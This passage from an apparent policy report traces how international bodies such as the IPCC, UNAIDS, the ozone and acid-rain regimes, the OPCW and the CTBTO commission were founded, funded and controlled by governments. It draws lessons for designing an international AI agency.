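In Johnson's random sample, international officials helped create about 40 percent of the organizations founded between 1945 and 1949, and between 55 and 80 percent of those founded in each decade since. The increase may be partly because there are now far more organizations whose staff could take part.

Much of the help behind her overall figure of 65 percent was minor. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012), a manuscript based on 180 randomly chosen organizations, sorts them by what the officials did. Governments created about 65 alone. In about 80 cases officials provided only support services, such as a secretariat for the talks, and in about 35, or one in five, there is clear evidence that they helped with the design. The true share could be higher, because the researchers assumed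 officials had only provided support where the records did not show how much they had done.

### Why governments may find these bodies harder to control

Johnson argues that officials who help design new organizations use that role to protect them from government interference. She looks at four means of government control: providing most of the money, holding frequent oversight meetings, having a veto, and filling all the delegates' seats. A government that gives these up at the start may struggle to get them back, because it would need similar powers to change the rules.

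The IPCC has some of this protection. The United States cannot cut off all the panel's funding, because UNEP and the WMO pay part of the costs. Five years after the IPCC was founded, Bolin also persuaded the panel to replace government officials with scientists in all its working groups, including the American-led one on policy.

Johnson's statistics are consistent with this. *Are states losing control to IOs?* (Busby 2015) reports that when officials design an organization with little or no input from governments, the likelihood of at least one oversight meeting a year falls by 46 percentage points. Another possible explanation is that governments may care less about technical subjects, and so both leave them to officials and supervise those officials less. Johnson tests for this, but it is hard to measure how much a government cares.

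UNAIDS, the UN's joint programme on HIV/AIDS, shows that officials can gain influence even over an organization they did not want. By the early 1990s, the WHO, the World Bank and four other UN bodies each had an AIDS programme. In 1993, donors including the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands demanded a single organization. When the six agencies objected, the donors threatened to cut their funding. The threat was weak because a new body would need the agencies' expertise and local contacts.

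The donors instead let the agencies design UNAIDS, which opened in 1996, but within limits. The agencies had first wanted to choose the board's members themselves. On the actual board, governments rotate through 22 seats, each founding agency has a permanent place, and civil society groups have five places without full voting rights.

Determined governments can do more than that. In the early 1980s, while Tolba's staff were planning an environment programme for the Caribbean, the Reagan administration cut its contribution to UNEP. The staff stayed in the negotiations but had less influence, and the 1983 treaty left out the specific targets they wanted.

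Busby praises Johnson's research but rejects her claim that governments are "losing control". They can cut an organization's funding, turn to other organizations or replace its leaders. He also thinks her cases involve too little power or money to show what happens when more is at stake. The IPCC only gives advice. The secretariat of the UN climate convention, which organizes the negotiations over what countries will do, has very little freedom. UNAIDS mainly coordinates and campaigns. The Global Fund, which pays for much of the treatment of AIDS and other diseases, has even more places for outsiders on its board. But after audits found that recipients had misused some money, American pressure led the board to appoint a new general manager in 2012, and the fund's director resigned.

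Busby's objection matters for AI. Even if officials can win some independence for a scientific panel, that is weak evidence that they could win it for an agency with power over AI companies, because governments guard security issues more closely.

### When the sponsor turned hostile

In 2002 the American scientist who chaired the IPCC was eligible for a second term. Fossil-fuel lobbyists and others with White House connections complained that he had not softened the panel's reports, and President George W. Bush refused to nominate him. The administration instead backed an Indian economist, and State Department staff campaigned abroad for him. The economist won, said he was no "toady" of the United States, and criticized its environmental policies.

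Johnson counts this as a failed intervention, but it seems to have partly succeeded, because the administration did remove a chair it disliked. However, the new chair did not follow its wishes, and the panel's reports remained just as grim.

President Trump went further on 7 January 2026, when he ordered the United States to leave 66 international organizations. They include the IPCC and the UN climate convention, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) states that federal agencies must stop participating in and funding these bodies.

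The panel continued after the United States, its original sponsor, left. In October 2026 it faced what Carbon Brief called a "serious funding crisis", after the remaining governments failed to agree on a budget for the rest of the current round of reports. In December they approved enough money to continue work into 2027. The dispute over the timetable began in 2024, before the United States left. By leaving, the United States gave up its place in the sessions that approve the summaries line by line, and with it much of the control it had probably wanted in 1987.

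## Whether scientific assessments led to binding rules

The IPCC has reviewed climate research for almost forty years and has never made a rule. Plans to build an AI agency in stages often begin with a similar panel. Such a plan can work only if the panel's findings lead governments to adopt binding rules or the panel itself gains powers. Environmental treaties are the best test of whether this happens, because governments have both assessed and regulated several kinds of pollution over decades.

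Many of these treaties begin with a framework convention that sets aims and creates institutions. Governments later add specific duties in protocols, which are separate treaties that each state can join or refuse.

| Field | Scientific steps | Treaty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Assessments in 1981, 1985, 1988 and 1989, then regular reports by standing panels | Convention 1985, first limits 1987, tighter limits from 1990 |
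| Acid rain in Europe | International study and monitoring programme 1977, mapping of damage from 1988 | Convention 1979, first limits 1985, limits based on a model 1994 and 1999 |
| Climate | Panel 1988, first report 1990, second report 1995 | Convention 1992, Kyoto Protocol 1997, Paris Agreement 2015 |
| Biodiversity | Panel 2012, first global report 2019 | Main convention 1992 |
| Chemicals | Panel 2025 | Global treaties 1989, 1998, 2001 and 2013 |

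A scientific report can come before a treaty without causing it, because governments that worry about a problem tend to fund research and open negotiations at about the same time.

### Ozone before the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Two other scientists had just shown how chlorine could destroy ozone, the gas that shields the earth from harmful ultraviolet light.

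The United States acted before any large international assessment. *Policy for science for policy* (Pielke and Betsill, 1997) stresses a 1977 law that told the EPA to regulate, without waiting for proof, any substance that might "reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and so endanger public health. Under other laws, American regulators banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps.

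International talks went more slowly. A UNEP meeting of 33 countries in Washington in 1977 led only to a plan for coordinating research. Monotonous Menagerie (2011), a blog that summarizes Edward Parson's history of the negotiations, attributes the deadlock over controls partly to industry pressure. By 1984 the world was producing more CFCs than before the spray-can bans.

New research at first made regulation less likely. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the threat to the ozone layer was somewhat smaller than it had thought. This helped members of Congress who wanted to remove the EPA's duty to regulate from the 1977 law and leave it only research, but their opponents in Congress stopped them. In 1984 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued the EPA. Pielke and Betsill argue that this lawsuit and its settlement, more than foreign pressure,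 brought the United States back into the negotiations.

In 1981 UNEP set up a group to draft a convention, and governments signed the result in Vienna in March 1985. The Vienna Convention called for research and exchanges of information but did not limit CFCs. The most thorough assessment of the period, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, came out only after the signing. About 150 scientists worked on its three volumes.

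In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica in early spring was about 40 percent below its 1960s level. American and Japanese satellites had not revealed the drop because their software rejected readings so far below what the models predicted. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, recalls that during the treaty talks most scientists still regarded this "ozone hole" as an anomaly.

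Benedick was the chief American negotiator in those talks, which opened in December 1986. A government document at the Reagan Library (2024) lists the American aims as an early freeze on emissions, later cuts of up to 95 percent, and regular scientific reviews that could tighten or loosen the limits. The European Community led the opposition. Benedick says his team came across an official Community instruction written on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer.

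In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialized countries to halve their use of five CFCs by about 1999 and to freeze their use of three related chemicals. In thirty years of measurements, scientists had not yet found a statistically significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people in industrialized countries live. Governments accepted the limits based on a theory and on computer models whose predictions changed each time scientists refined them.

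### Science, substitutes or American pressure

Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, argues that a network of atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials in several countries influenced the timing and strictness of the rules on these chemicals. Members of this network, which he calls an "epistemic community", collected information, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies.

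Other writers give more weight to industry. In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, announced its support for an international cap on the growth of emissions, which ended the industry's united opposition. It had spent some $70 million on research into substitutes in the late 1970s, and many observers suspected it wanted a treaty to create a market for them. But Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that even in 1988 nobody expected the leading substitute for refrigerators to be in commercial production before 1993. In 1987 DuPont led in research but had no product ready to replace CFCs in refrigerators. Falkner also thinks growing scientific evidence was one reason DuPont changed its position.

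These causes are hard to separate because several of them changed at once between 1984 and 1987. Someone who already knows when governments signed can also make almost any theory about science, state power, industry, campaigners or the media fit. In a class exercise, *CFCs and Other Ozone Depleting Substances* (1995), the political scientist Ronald Mitchell gave students a timeline of the negotiations without dates and asked them to use these theories to predict when governments would sign.

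American law and pressure probably best explain why the talks moved from research to numerical limits. The chemists' theory was ten years old by then, and the Academy's report had recently made the danger look smaller. But without the theory, there would have been nothing to negotiate. American diplomats would also have had a weaker case in Europe without an assessment written jointly by scientists from several countries. Substitutes mattered most after 1987, when governments had to decide how fast to make cuts.

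### The ozone panels

In March 1988 an international group of scientists reported that ozone had declined over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan between 1969 and 1986. They also blamed CFCs and related chemicals for the Antarctic ozone hole. The models behind the Montreal Protocol had predicted neither the decline nor the hole, so they probably underestimated future losses.

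The protocol already had a procedure for dealing with such news. Article 6 requires members to review the limits at least every four years and to convene panels of experts who report to them before each review. Separate panels cover atmospheric science, effects on health and the environment, and technology and costs. Members can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list by a decision that binds all of them without new ratifications, much as ICAO's Council amends its annexes. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each state has to ratify.

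NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (1998) shows that scientific reports preceded several changes to the Montreal Protocol. Scientists reported in 1989, and governments tightened the protocol in London in 1990. Reports in 1991 and 1994 came before further changes in 1992 and 1995. By Benedick's count, the list of controlled chemicals grew from eight to more than ninety.

In December 1995, the member governments defined what they needed to know from the 1998 report. A steering group then suggested authors, 124 scientists reviewed the drafts by mail, and 73 participants met in the Swiss Alps to settle the text and write the summary. Unlike at the IPCC, government delegates did not approve the summary line by line.

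The science panel could say how much chlorine the atmosphere could take, but governments also needed to know whether industry could manage without CFCs. Thirteen producers pooled their safety tests of substitutes, and DuPont spent more than $75 million on research in 1988 and 1989. Falkner argues that these commercial choices determined how quickly regulation advanced. The 1987 protocol did not cover HCFCs, which harm ozone less than CFCs do. Companies therefore expanded HCFC production, even though scientists had warned in 1988 that these chemicals might also prove unacceptable. DuPont invested heavily in HCFCs, while its British rival ICI moved faster to chlorine-free chemicals. By the early 1990s, European governments wanted an earlier end to HCFCs than the United States did.

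Governments later sped up the phase-out of HCFCs and in 2016 agreed to cut the chemicals that replaced them, which warm the climate. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about the middle of this century, according to ECO Magazine's *Montreal Protocol Emerges as a Powerful Climate Treaty*. The panels still only advise, and member governments make every decision.

### Acid rain and the common model

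In 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén wrote in a newspaper that sulphur emissions across Europe were making rain and lakes more acidic. Sweden raised the matter at the OECD, where most delegates thought sulphur was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Swedish delegate persuaded them by pointing out that radioactivity from Chinese bomb tests had travelled between continents.

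Eleven countries then measured how far sulphur travelled. Their 1977 report concluded that emissions from abroad measurably affected the air in every European country. Scientists also drew up tables, known as "blame matrices", of how much pollution each country sent to each of the others. Also in 1977, European governments began a shared monitoring programme, EMEP, which later had modelling centres in Norway and Moscow.

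Thirty-two countries signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in 1979, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution*. The study had settled whether pollution crossed borders in significant amounts, which the treaty depended on, but not who should cut emissions. The heaviest polluters refused any targets, and Byrne (2015) notes in *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* that the text had no numerical limits, timetables or means of enforcement.

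The first limits on sulphur emissions owed more to public alarm and diplomatic pressure than to scientific assessments. In 1980 a German soil scientist, Bernhard Ulrich, warned that sulphur was threatening Europe's forests, and newspapers printed many pictures of dying trees. Grennfelt and colleagues say the alarms were often exaggerated and that scientists had trouble showing that acid rain was the only cause. West Germany nevertheless acted almost at once. In 1984 Sweden and other governments formed the "30% Club", promising to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 percent, and shamed others into following. The 1985 protocol required the same cut from every member, however much damage its emissions did. Britain, Poland, Spain and the United States did not join.

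The members reached the target, but some scholars doubt that the protocol was the main reason. Heavy industry was shrinking and energy policies were changing anyway. In Eastern Europe, emissions fell substantially only around 1990, when the communist governments and much of their industry collapsed.

Governments decided in 1988 to base the next round on "critical loads". A critical load is the amount of pollution that a lake, soil or forest can receive without significant harm. The method had four steps:

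1. Each country mapped the critical loads of its own territory.
2. EMEP's models estimated how much pollution from each country landed in each square of a map of Europe.
3. A computer model at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre in Austria, looked for the cheapest set of national cuts that would reach a chosen target.
4. Governments negotiated a ceiling for each country, starting from these results.

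For the 1994 sulphur protocol, governments aimed to close 60 percent of the gap between pollution and critical loads. If a square could tolerate 4 units of sulphur and received 10, the gap was 6 units, and the target would remove 3.6. The calculations had already left out the most sensitive 5 percent of ecosystems in each square because protecting them would have cost too much. Byrne points out that governments then weakened the target further, again citing costs. The model therefore strongly influenced how governments divided the cuts among themselves, but had much less influence on how deep the cuts were.

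Governments trusted the model partly because they supplied the data and could recheck the results. A 1984 protocol had also given EMEP secure funding. A 1999 protocol extended the approach to several pollutants together. The European Commission was so dissatisfied with the protocol's limits that it did not sign, and the EU wrote stricter limits into its own law in 2001. Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by at least 80 percent from their peak, but the protocols caused only part of that decline.

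### Climate negotiations outside the panel

A UN legal history, *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, describes the founding of the IPCC as a first step towards a binding convention. But UNEP and the WMO began preparing for treaty talks in 1989, according to Climate Policy Info Hub, before the IPCC completed its first report in August 1990.

In December 1990 the General Assembly set up a separate committee to negotiate the treaty. UNEP and the WMO, the panel's parent organizations, would support the talks but not run them, as the Asian Development Bank's *General Assembly Resolution 45/212* records. More than 150 states took part in five sessions between February 1991 and May 1992, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Establishment of the INC/FCCC*. The resulting framework convention committed governments to prevent dangerous interference with the climate but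 set no binding limit on any country's emissions.

The first report probably helped the talks to finish quickly, because delegates could start from findings that their own governments had approved. Later reports are harder to connect to later treaties. The second report came out in 1995, and two years later the Kyoto Protocol set binding targets to cut industrialized countries' emissions by about 5 percent from 1990 levels. The United States never ratified it, and it took effect only in 2005. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and reports on its progress. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) ranks this kind of self-reporting among the least intrusive ways to monitor compliance.

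The evidence that people are warming the climate grew much stronger between 1997 and 2015, yet governments moved from negotiated targets to targets that each country sets for itself. More countries took part as a result, but the stronger evidence did not lead to stricter obligations. The most likely reason is that replacing fossil fuels would have cost more than replacing CFCs. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell substitutes to the same customers, while almost every part of a modern economy used fossil fuels.

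The IPCC has come closest to setting standards with its methods for counting greenhouse gas emissions. Governments have to use these methods in their reports under the Paris Agreement. The parties to the climate treaties, not the IPCC, made them compulsory.

### Panels that came after the treaties

In biodiversity and chemicals, governments wrote the main treaties before they set up global scientific panels. They signed the Convention on Biological Diversity in 1992 and founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services twenty years later. The platform was modelled partly on the IPCC and published its first global report in 2019. In 2022 governments set new targets, such as protecting 30 percent of land and sea by 2030, but these are not legally binding.

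Governments concluded global treaties on hazardous waste, trade in dangerous chemicals, long-lasting toxic chemicals and mercury before they created a general panel on chemicals, waste and pollution in June 2025. The treaty on long-lasting toxic chemicals has had its own scientific committee since the 2000s. The committee examines each chemical that a government proposes to ban and makes a recommendation, which member governments can accept or reject.

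It is too early to judge the full effect of either new panel. But the two fields show that governments can regulate without a large assessment body, as long as they have another source of scientific advice.

### When governments listen, and when they wait

*Information as Influence*, by Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, argues that an assessment changes decisions when its audience finds it relevant to a choice they face, scientifically credible and produced by a fair process. *Global environmental assessments* (Mitchell 2006) compares several assessments and supports the same three conditions.

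The ozone panels answered questions that governments had asked ahead of a decision. European governments could check the acid rain model themselves, and they had drawn the maps it used. The three conditions can conflict. Broad government participation won trust for the IPCC but slowed its work. Ho and colleagues expect the same problem for an AI panel with broad political representation, and they suggest that the speed of AI progress may call for smaller, less formal groups of experts.

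These conditions explain past cases better than they predict new ones, because a researcher who knows that governments ignored a report can usually find some group that thought it irrelevant or unfair.

An assessment can also give governments a reason to wait, and some American agencies had backed the IPCC hoping it would do so. Benedick says some governments used uncertainty as an excuse to put off decisions on CFCs. He accuses Britain of cutting off money, for political reasons, to the scientists who had found the ozone hole. American chemical companies replaced the money because they wanted an answer, whatever it was.

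It is hard to show that a panel caused a delay, since reluctant governments might have waited anyway. But the ozone case suggests how founders can reduce the risk. The American law of 1977 set in advance how much evidence would require action, and the Montreal Protocol fixed dates for reviewing its limits. The IPCC's reports have no such threshold, and governments can receive report after report without having to decide anything.

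### Which links hold up

| Proposed link | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone panels led to tighter limits after 1987 | Strong | The treaty required the reviews, and governments repeatedly acted after them |
| The acid rain model shaped the protocols of 1994 and 1999 | Strong for dividing the cuts, weak for their depth | Negotiators started from its results but chose weaker targets |
| The 1977 sulphur study led to the 1979 convention | Fairly strong | It settled whether pollution crossed borders |
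| The first IPCC report led to the 1992 convention | Moderate | It helped the talks, but preparations had already begun |
| Later IPCC reports led to Kyoto and Paris | Mostly a sequence in time | Duties did not become stricter as the evidence grew |
| *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* led to the Vienna Convention | None | Governments signed first |
| A panel became a regulator | None | It did not happen in any of the five fields |

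The link between scientific assessments and binding rules was strongest when the scientific body worked under a treaty, where governments had already agreed to revisit the subject and had a way to change the rules. The UN's AI panel has no such treaty, so it is more like the IPCC in 1988 than the ozone panels. Governments would have to negotiate binding rules elsewhere, for example through a framework convention on AI.

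## The OPCW and the test-ban body before their treaties took effect

Unlike the IPCC, an organization with inspectors usually has to wait years for governments to ratify its treaty. For two arms-control treaties of the 1990s, governments set up preparatory commissions to work during the wait. The commission for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) lasted just over four years. The commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has existed for thirty years and runs a worldwide network for detecting nuclear explosions, although the treaty is still not in force.

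### The negotiation in Geneva

A 1925 protocol banned the use of chemical weapons in war but let states make and store them. The disarmament conference in Geneva took up a full ban in 1968. It soon split off biological weapons, which governments were willing to ban without inspections. The chemical weapons ban took another twenty years, mainly because the United States and the Soviet Union had the largest stocks and could not agree on how to check each other.

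In April 1984 Vice President George Bush brought an American draft treaty to Geneva under which inspectors could demand entry to suspect sites at short notice. The Soviet government rejected this as a licence to spy. In August 1987, under Mikhail Gorbachev, it accepted inspections that a state could not refuse. American military and intelligence agencies now had to think about foreign inspectors at their own secret sites, and in 1991 the United States proposed weaker rules than it had in 1984.

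The two countries also negotiated directly with each other. They agreed in 1989 to exchange data on their stocks, and in 1990 to stop production and destroy most of what they had. In May 1991, soon after the war with Iraq, President Bush dropped American demands to keep a small stockpile and the right to retaliate with chemical weapons. Other governments had objected that these exceptions would make the ban unequal.

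Negotiators finished the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992, and 130 states signed it in Paris in January 1993. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, calls it the most comprehensive disarmament treaty ever negotiated.

### The chemical industry and the inspections

The treaty had to cover civilian factories because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step.

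Trade associations from the main producing countries supported the ban and met the negotiators regularly from the late 1980s. Companies let officials practise inspections in working plants, which helped both sides learn what inspectors needed to see and what would reveal trade secrets. The industry wanted to repair its reputation after Western firms supplied Iraq's weapons programme. It also wanted, and got, predictable limits on inspections.

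| Group of chemicals | Example | Rule for factories |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Production only in small amounts, for purposes such as research and medicine |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Inspections of up to 96 hours, with at least 48 hours' notice |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | Inspections of up to 24 hours, with at least 120 hours' notice |

A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a "challenge inspection" anywhere on the other's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop one only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. These limits made the inspections acceptable to the United States, but they also give a violator time to clean up. No member requested a challenge inspection in the organization's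 first twenty-five years.

### The commission in The Hague

The Paris conference also created a preparatory commission, which first met in The Hague in February 1993. All signatories belonged to it and decided everything by consensus. Its *Final Report* (1997) describes what it achieved and what it failed to settle.

The OPCW Preparatory Commission's first difficulty was that nobody knew when the OPCW would open. The treaty would take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no earlier than January 1995. If the commission hired inspectors too early, governments might pay them for years to do nothing, but if it waited too long, nobody would be there to enforce the treaty when it took effect. In December 1993 the commission recorded a warning that an early start would strain its staff, especially in buying equipment, setting up a laboratory and training inspectors.

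The OPCW's Preparatory Commission divided its work into two phases, each with its own budget. In the first, a staff of up to 123 wrote procedures and prepared purchases. The second would begin automatically on the day of the 65th ratification and add 106 posts.

The chemical weapons treaty did not take effect as early as expected. Only five states ratified it between the commission's spring and summer sessions of 1995, according to the *Report of the Commission* (1995). Hungary became the 65th state to ratify on 31 October 1996, and a second-phase budget of 30.4 million guilders took effect the same day. In January 1997, less than four months before the treaty took effect, 148 trainee inspectors began their courses. The commission had already opened its laboratory by then, and it bought about 15,000 items of equipment in all. By 11 April, it had filled 175 of its 229 posts.

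About twenty expert groups worked out the technical rules. They set specifications for inspection equipment, tested outside laboratories that might analyse samples, and compiled reference data for identifying chemicals. They also planned for the initial rush of work, for example by having a team inspect similar factories in one region one after another.

The commission's list of unresolved issues still had sixty-three entries. Some were minor, but others concerned the organization's main work:

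- Members had not agreed on the OPCW's budget for 1997 or on who would pay for some of the inspections.
- They had no agreed procedures for challenge inspections or for investigating the alleged use of chemical weapons.
- They disagreed about how to treat old weapons made between 1925 and 1946.
- They had not decided whether rules on "production" covered biological processes, or what to do about factories that process castor beans, which contain the poison ricin.

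The list was probably long partly because the commission worked by consensus, so any signatory could hold up a decision, even one that had not yet ratified. The OPCW began inspecting in June 1997 anyway, and its members settled the meaning of "production" that December. The commission had done enough for inspectors to start, but it left most of the politically difficult questions to the states that joined.

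Many governments also failed to pay on time. In mid-April 1997, 97 of the commission's 162 members still owed a total of 11.3 million guilders for the second phase, more than a third of that phase's budget.

### The deadline and the US Senate

President Clinton sent the Chemical Weapons Convention to the Senate in November 1993. Jesse Helms, who became chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1995, opposed it. In September 1996 the administration asked the Senate to cancel a planned vote because it expected to lose.

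Seven weeks later Hungary ratified the treaty, which meant it would take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States had joined. A country outside the treaty would have no seat on the first Executive Council, and its citizens could not work as inspectors. Members would also have to restrict their trade with it in some chemicals. The American chemical industry's trade association warned that its companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports.

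The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, and the United States ratified it the next day. Eighty-seven states had joined by the time it took effect.

Besides the deadline, concessions helped bring about the deal. Helms allowed the vote after Clinton agreed to reorganize the government's foreign affairs agencies, and the Senate attached twenty-eight conditions, one of which forbids the OPCW to send samples from American sites to laboratories abroad. But the supporters could have bargained with Helms at any time since 1995, and the approaching deadline best explains why they reached a deal that April.

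### A treaty that needs 44 states

The Geneva conference began negotiating a ban on all nuclear test explosions in 1994. Britain, China and Russia wanted to be sure it would bind India, Israel and Pakistan, which were outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had nuclear weapons or the means to build them. The negotiators listed 44 states that had taken part in the conference and had nuclear reactors. The treaty will take effect 180 days after all 44 have ratified it.

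India saw this clause as pressure on a country that had decided not to sign, and blocked consensus in Geneva. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which endorsed it by 158 votes to 3 on 10 September 1996. The treaty opened for signature two weeks later, and 71 states signed on the first day.

The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows that 35 of the 44 have ratified. Indonesia was the most recent, in 2012. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it was matching the American position.

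### The monitoring network

The signatories created the test-ban commission in November 1996, and its staff started work in Vienna the following March. Although it is called a preparatory commission, it already does much of the planned organization's work, as PICAO, the provisional aviation body, did. The treaty gave it a legal reason to begin early by requiring the monitoring system to be ready on the day the treaty takes effect.

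| Type of station | What it detects | Certified by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Shock waves in the ground | 155 of 170 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 of 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 54 of 60 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles, and gases at some stations | 73 of 80 |

The stations send their data to Vienna, where analysts look for events that might be explosions and pass the results to the signatories. Governments judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. The commission also supplies data for tsunami warnings, which gives governments another reason to support it. It had 325 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of about $139 million for the year.

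North Korea's six nuclear explosions between 2006 and 2017 tested the monitoring network. More than twenty seismic stations recorded the first explosion, although it was small and the network was only partly built. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon, which showed that the explosion had been nuclear. The network also recorded the larger test of 2009 but found no radioactive gas. After the 2013 test, a station in Japan took almost eight weeks to detect any.

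The 2009 result shows why the treaty also provides for on-site inspections. Seismic stations can locate an explosion, but if the gas stays underground, inspectors may have to search the area for proof. The commission cannot send them until the treaty takes effect, and even then the new organization's Executive Council would have to approve each request.

For now the test-ban commission can only practise inspections. About 250 experts took part in an exercise in Namibia in October and November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). The commission's head, Robert Floyd, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that one team acted as inspectors and others as officials of the inspected country, while the organizers hid evidence of an imaginary test for the inspectors to find. Russian experts took part, although Russia no longer counts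 as having ratified the treaty.

The lack of inspections became a more serious problem when President Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the group's director, Daryl Kimball, warns that very small tests at the old test sites might go undetected, and that an accusation is hard to settle without inspections. He suggests voluntary measures instead. One idea, from a former head of the US nuclear weapons agency, is for the United States, Russia and China to take radiation detectors to one another's experiments.

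### Comparing the two clauses

| | Chemical weapons treaty | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifications required | Any 65 | All 44 on a list |
| States that can block it alone | None | Any of the 44 |
| Time from signature to entry into force | Four years and three months | Not in force after thirty years |
| Main risk | Starting without the states that matter most | Never starting |

The chemical treaty's drafters took a serious risk by letting it take effect without Russia, which had the largest stockpile and ratified only in November 1997. If both Russia and the United States had stayed out, the OPCW would have overseen the destruction of few weapons. Both joined, and by July 2023 members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared up to then. The OPCW now has 193 members.

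If the test-ban treaty had needed only 65 ratifications, from any states, it would have taken effect in March 2001. The 65th state ratified in September 2000, according to the dates in the CTBTO's list and counting Russia's ratification that year. The permanent organization could then have inspected its members, but not the United States, China or India unless they joined. Some governments also might not have ratified so early if doing so had bound them while their rivals stayed free to test.

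The IAEA needed eighteen ratifications to start, including at least three from the five leading nuclear powers. No single country could block the agency, but it could not start with only minor countries. If an AI treaty required ratification by both the United States and China, each could prevent it from taking effect.

A fixed start date would put pressure on the United States only if it stood to lose something by staying out. In 1997 the chemical industry stood to lose exports. AI companies would need a comparable reason to support joining, such as access to members' markets. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an AI agreement could also attract members by sharing safe applications, much as the OPCW supports the peaceful use of chemistry.

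### Whether a provisional body relieves the pressure to finish

A provisional body might make ratification less urgent by giving governments what they want without it. Signatories of the test-ban treaty receive the network's data and help run the commission without ratifying. China and the United States both host stations, including a Chinese one that the commission certified in 2025, and neither country has to accept inspections in return. None of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect has done so since 2012, while the network has kept growing.

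The OPCW's commission offered governments much less than the test-ban body did. It trained inspectors but carried out no inspections, so a government that wanted the treaty's benefits had to wait for the treaty to take effect and then join. This fits the idea that governments are under more pressure to ratify when the interim body is less useful, but the comparison cannot prove it because the two treaties differed in so many other ways.

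PICAO's history weakens the argument, since governments still ratified ICAO's Convention while PICAO was doing much of the practical work. The cases of India, North Korea and Pakistan weaken it too. They have not signed the test-ban treaty and so have no right to a signatory's benefits, but this has not persuaded them to join.

The commission's work may even remove a reason for refusing to ratify. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* reports that Israel has called a robust verification system in the Middle East one of its main considerations before ratifying, and has complained about missing stations and data in the region. In 1999, when the commission was less than three years old and had little to show, many American senators doubted that anyone could detect cheating. The network is now far better, but the Senate has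 not voted again, so better monitoring was not enough by itself.

The provisional commission has probably done little to delay the treaty. The nine states that still need to ratify it are mostly worried about their rivals' weapons or want to keep the option of testing, and closing the commission would not change that. It would, however, remove the monitoring network that makes secret tests harder. Since 1998, only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon.

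Because its treaty is not in force, the commission depends on states' goodwill. Only 50 of the 89 countries that host its facilities have signed an agreement or arrangement with it, and by the end of 2025 it had collected about 84 percent of that year's dues, down from about 95 percent a year earlier. Members that pay the commission now will owe less later, because the treaty requires the permanent organization to deduct those payments from their dues, according to the text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). The EU has urged states to pay their arrears and is concerned about the commission's frozen budget, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

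Entry into force would not necessarily solve the funding problem. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid. The OPCW warned that it might have to pause its work on destroying banned munitions in Syria.

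## How the first international AI bodies were founded

Governments have been creating international bodies for AI since 2020, using most of the legal routes that earlier founders used. Those that opened did so within two years of the first proposal, faster than ICAO's permanent organization or the IAEA.

| Body | Main sponsor | Legal route | First proposal | Start of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI | Canada and France | Joint statement, with the OECD as host | 2018 | June 2020 |
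| International AI Safety Report | Britain | Agreement at a summit | November 2023 | May 2024 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | United States | Joint statement | May 2024 | November 2024 |
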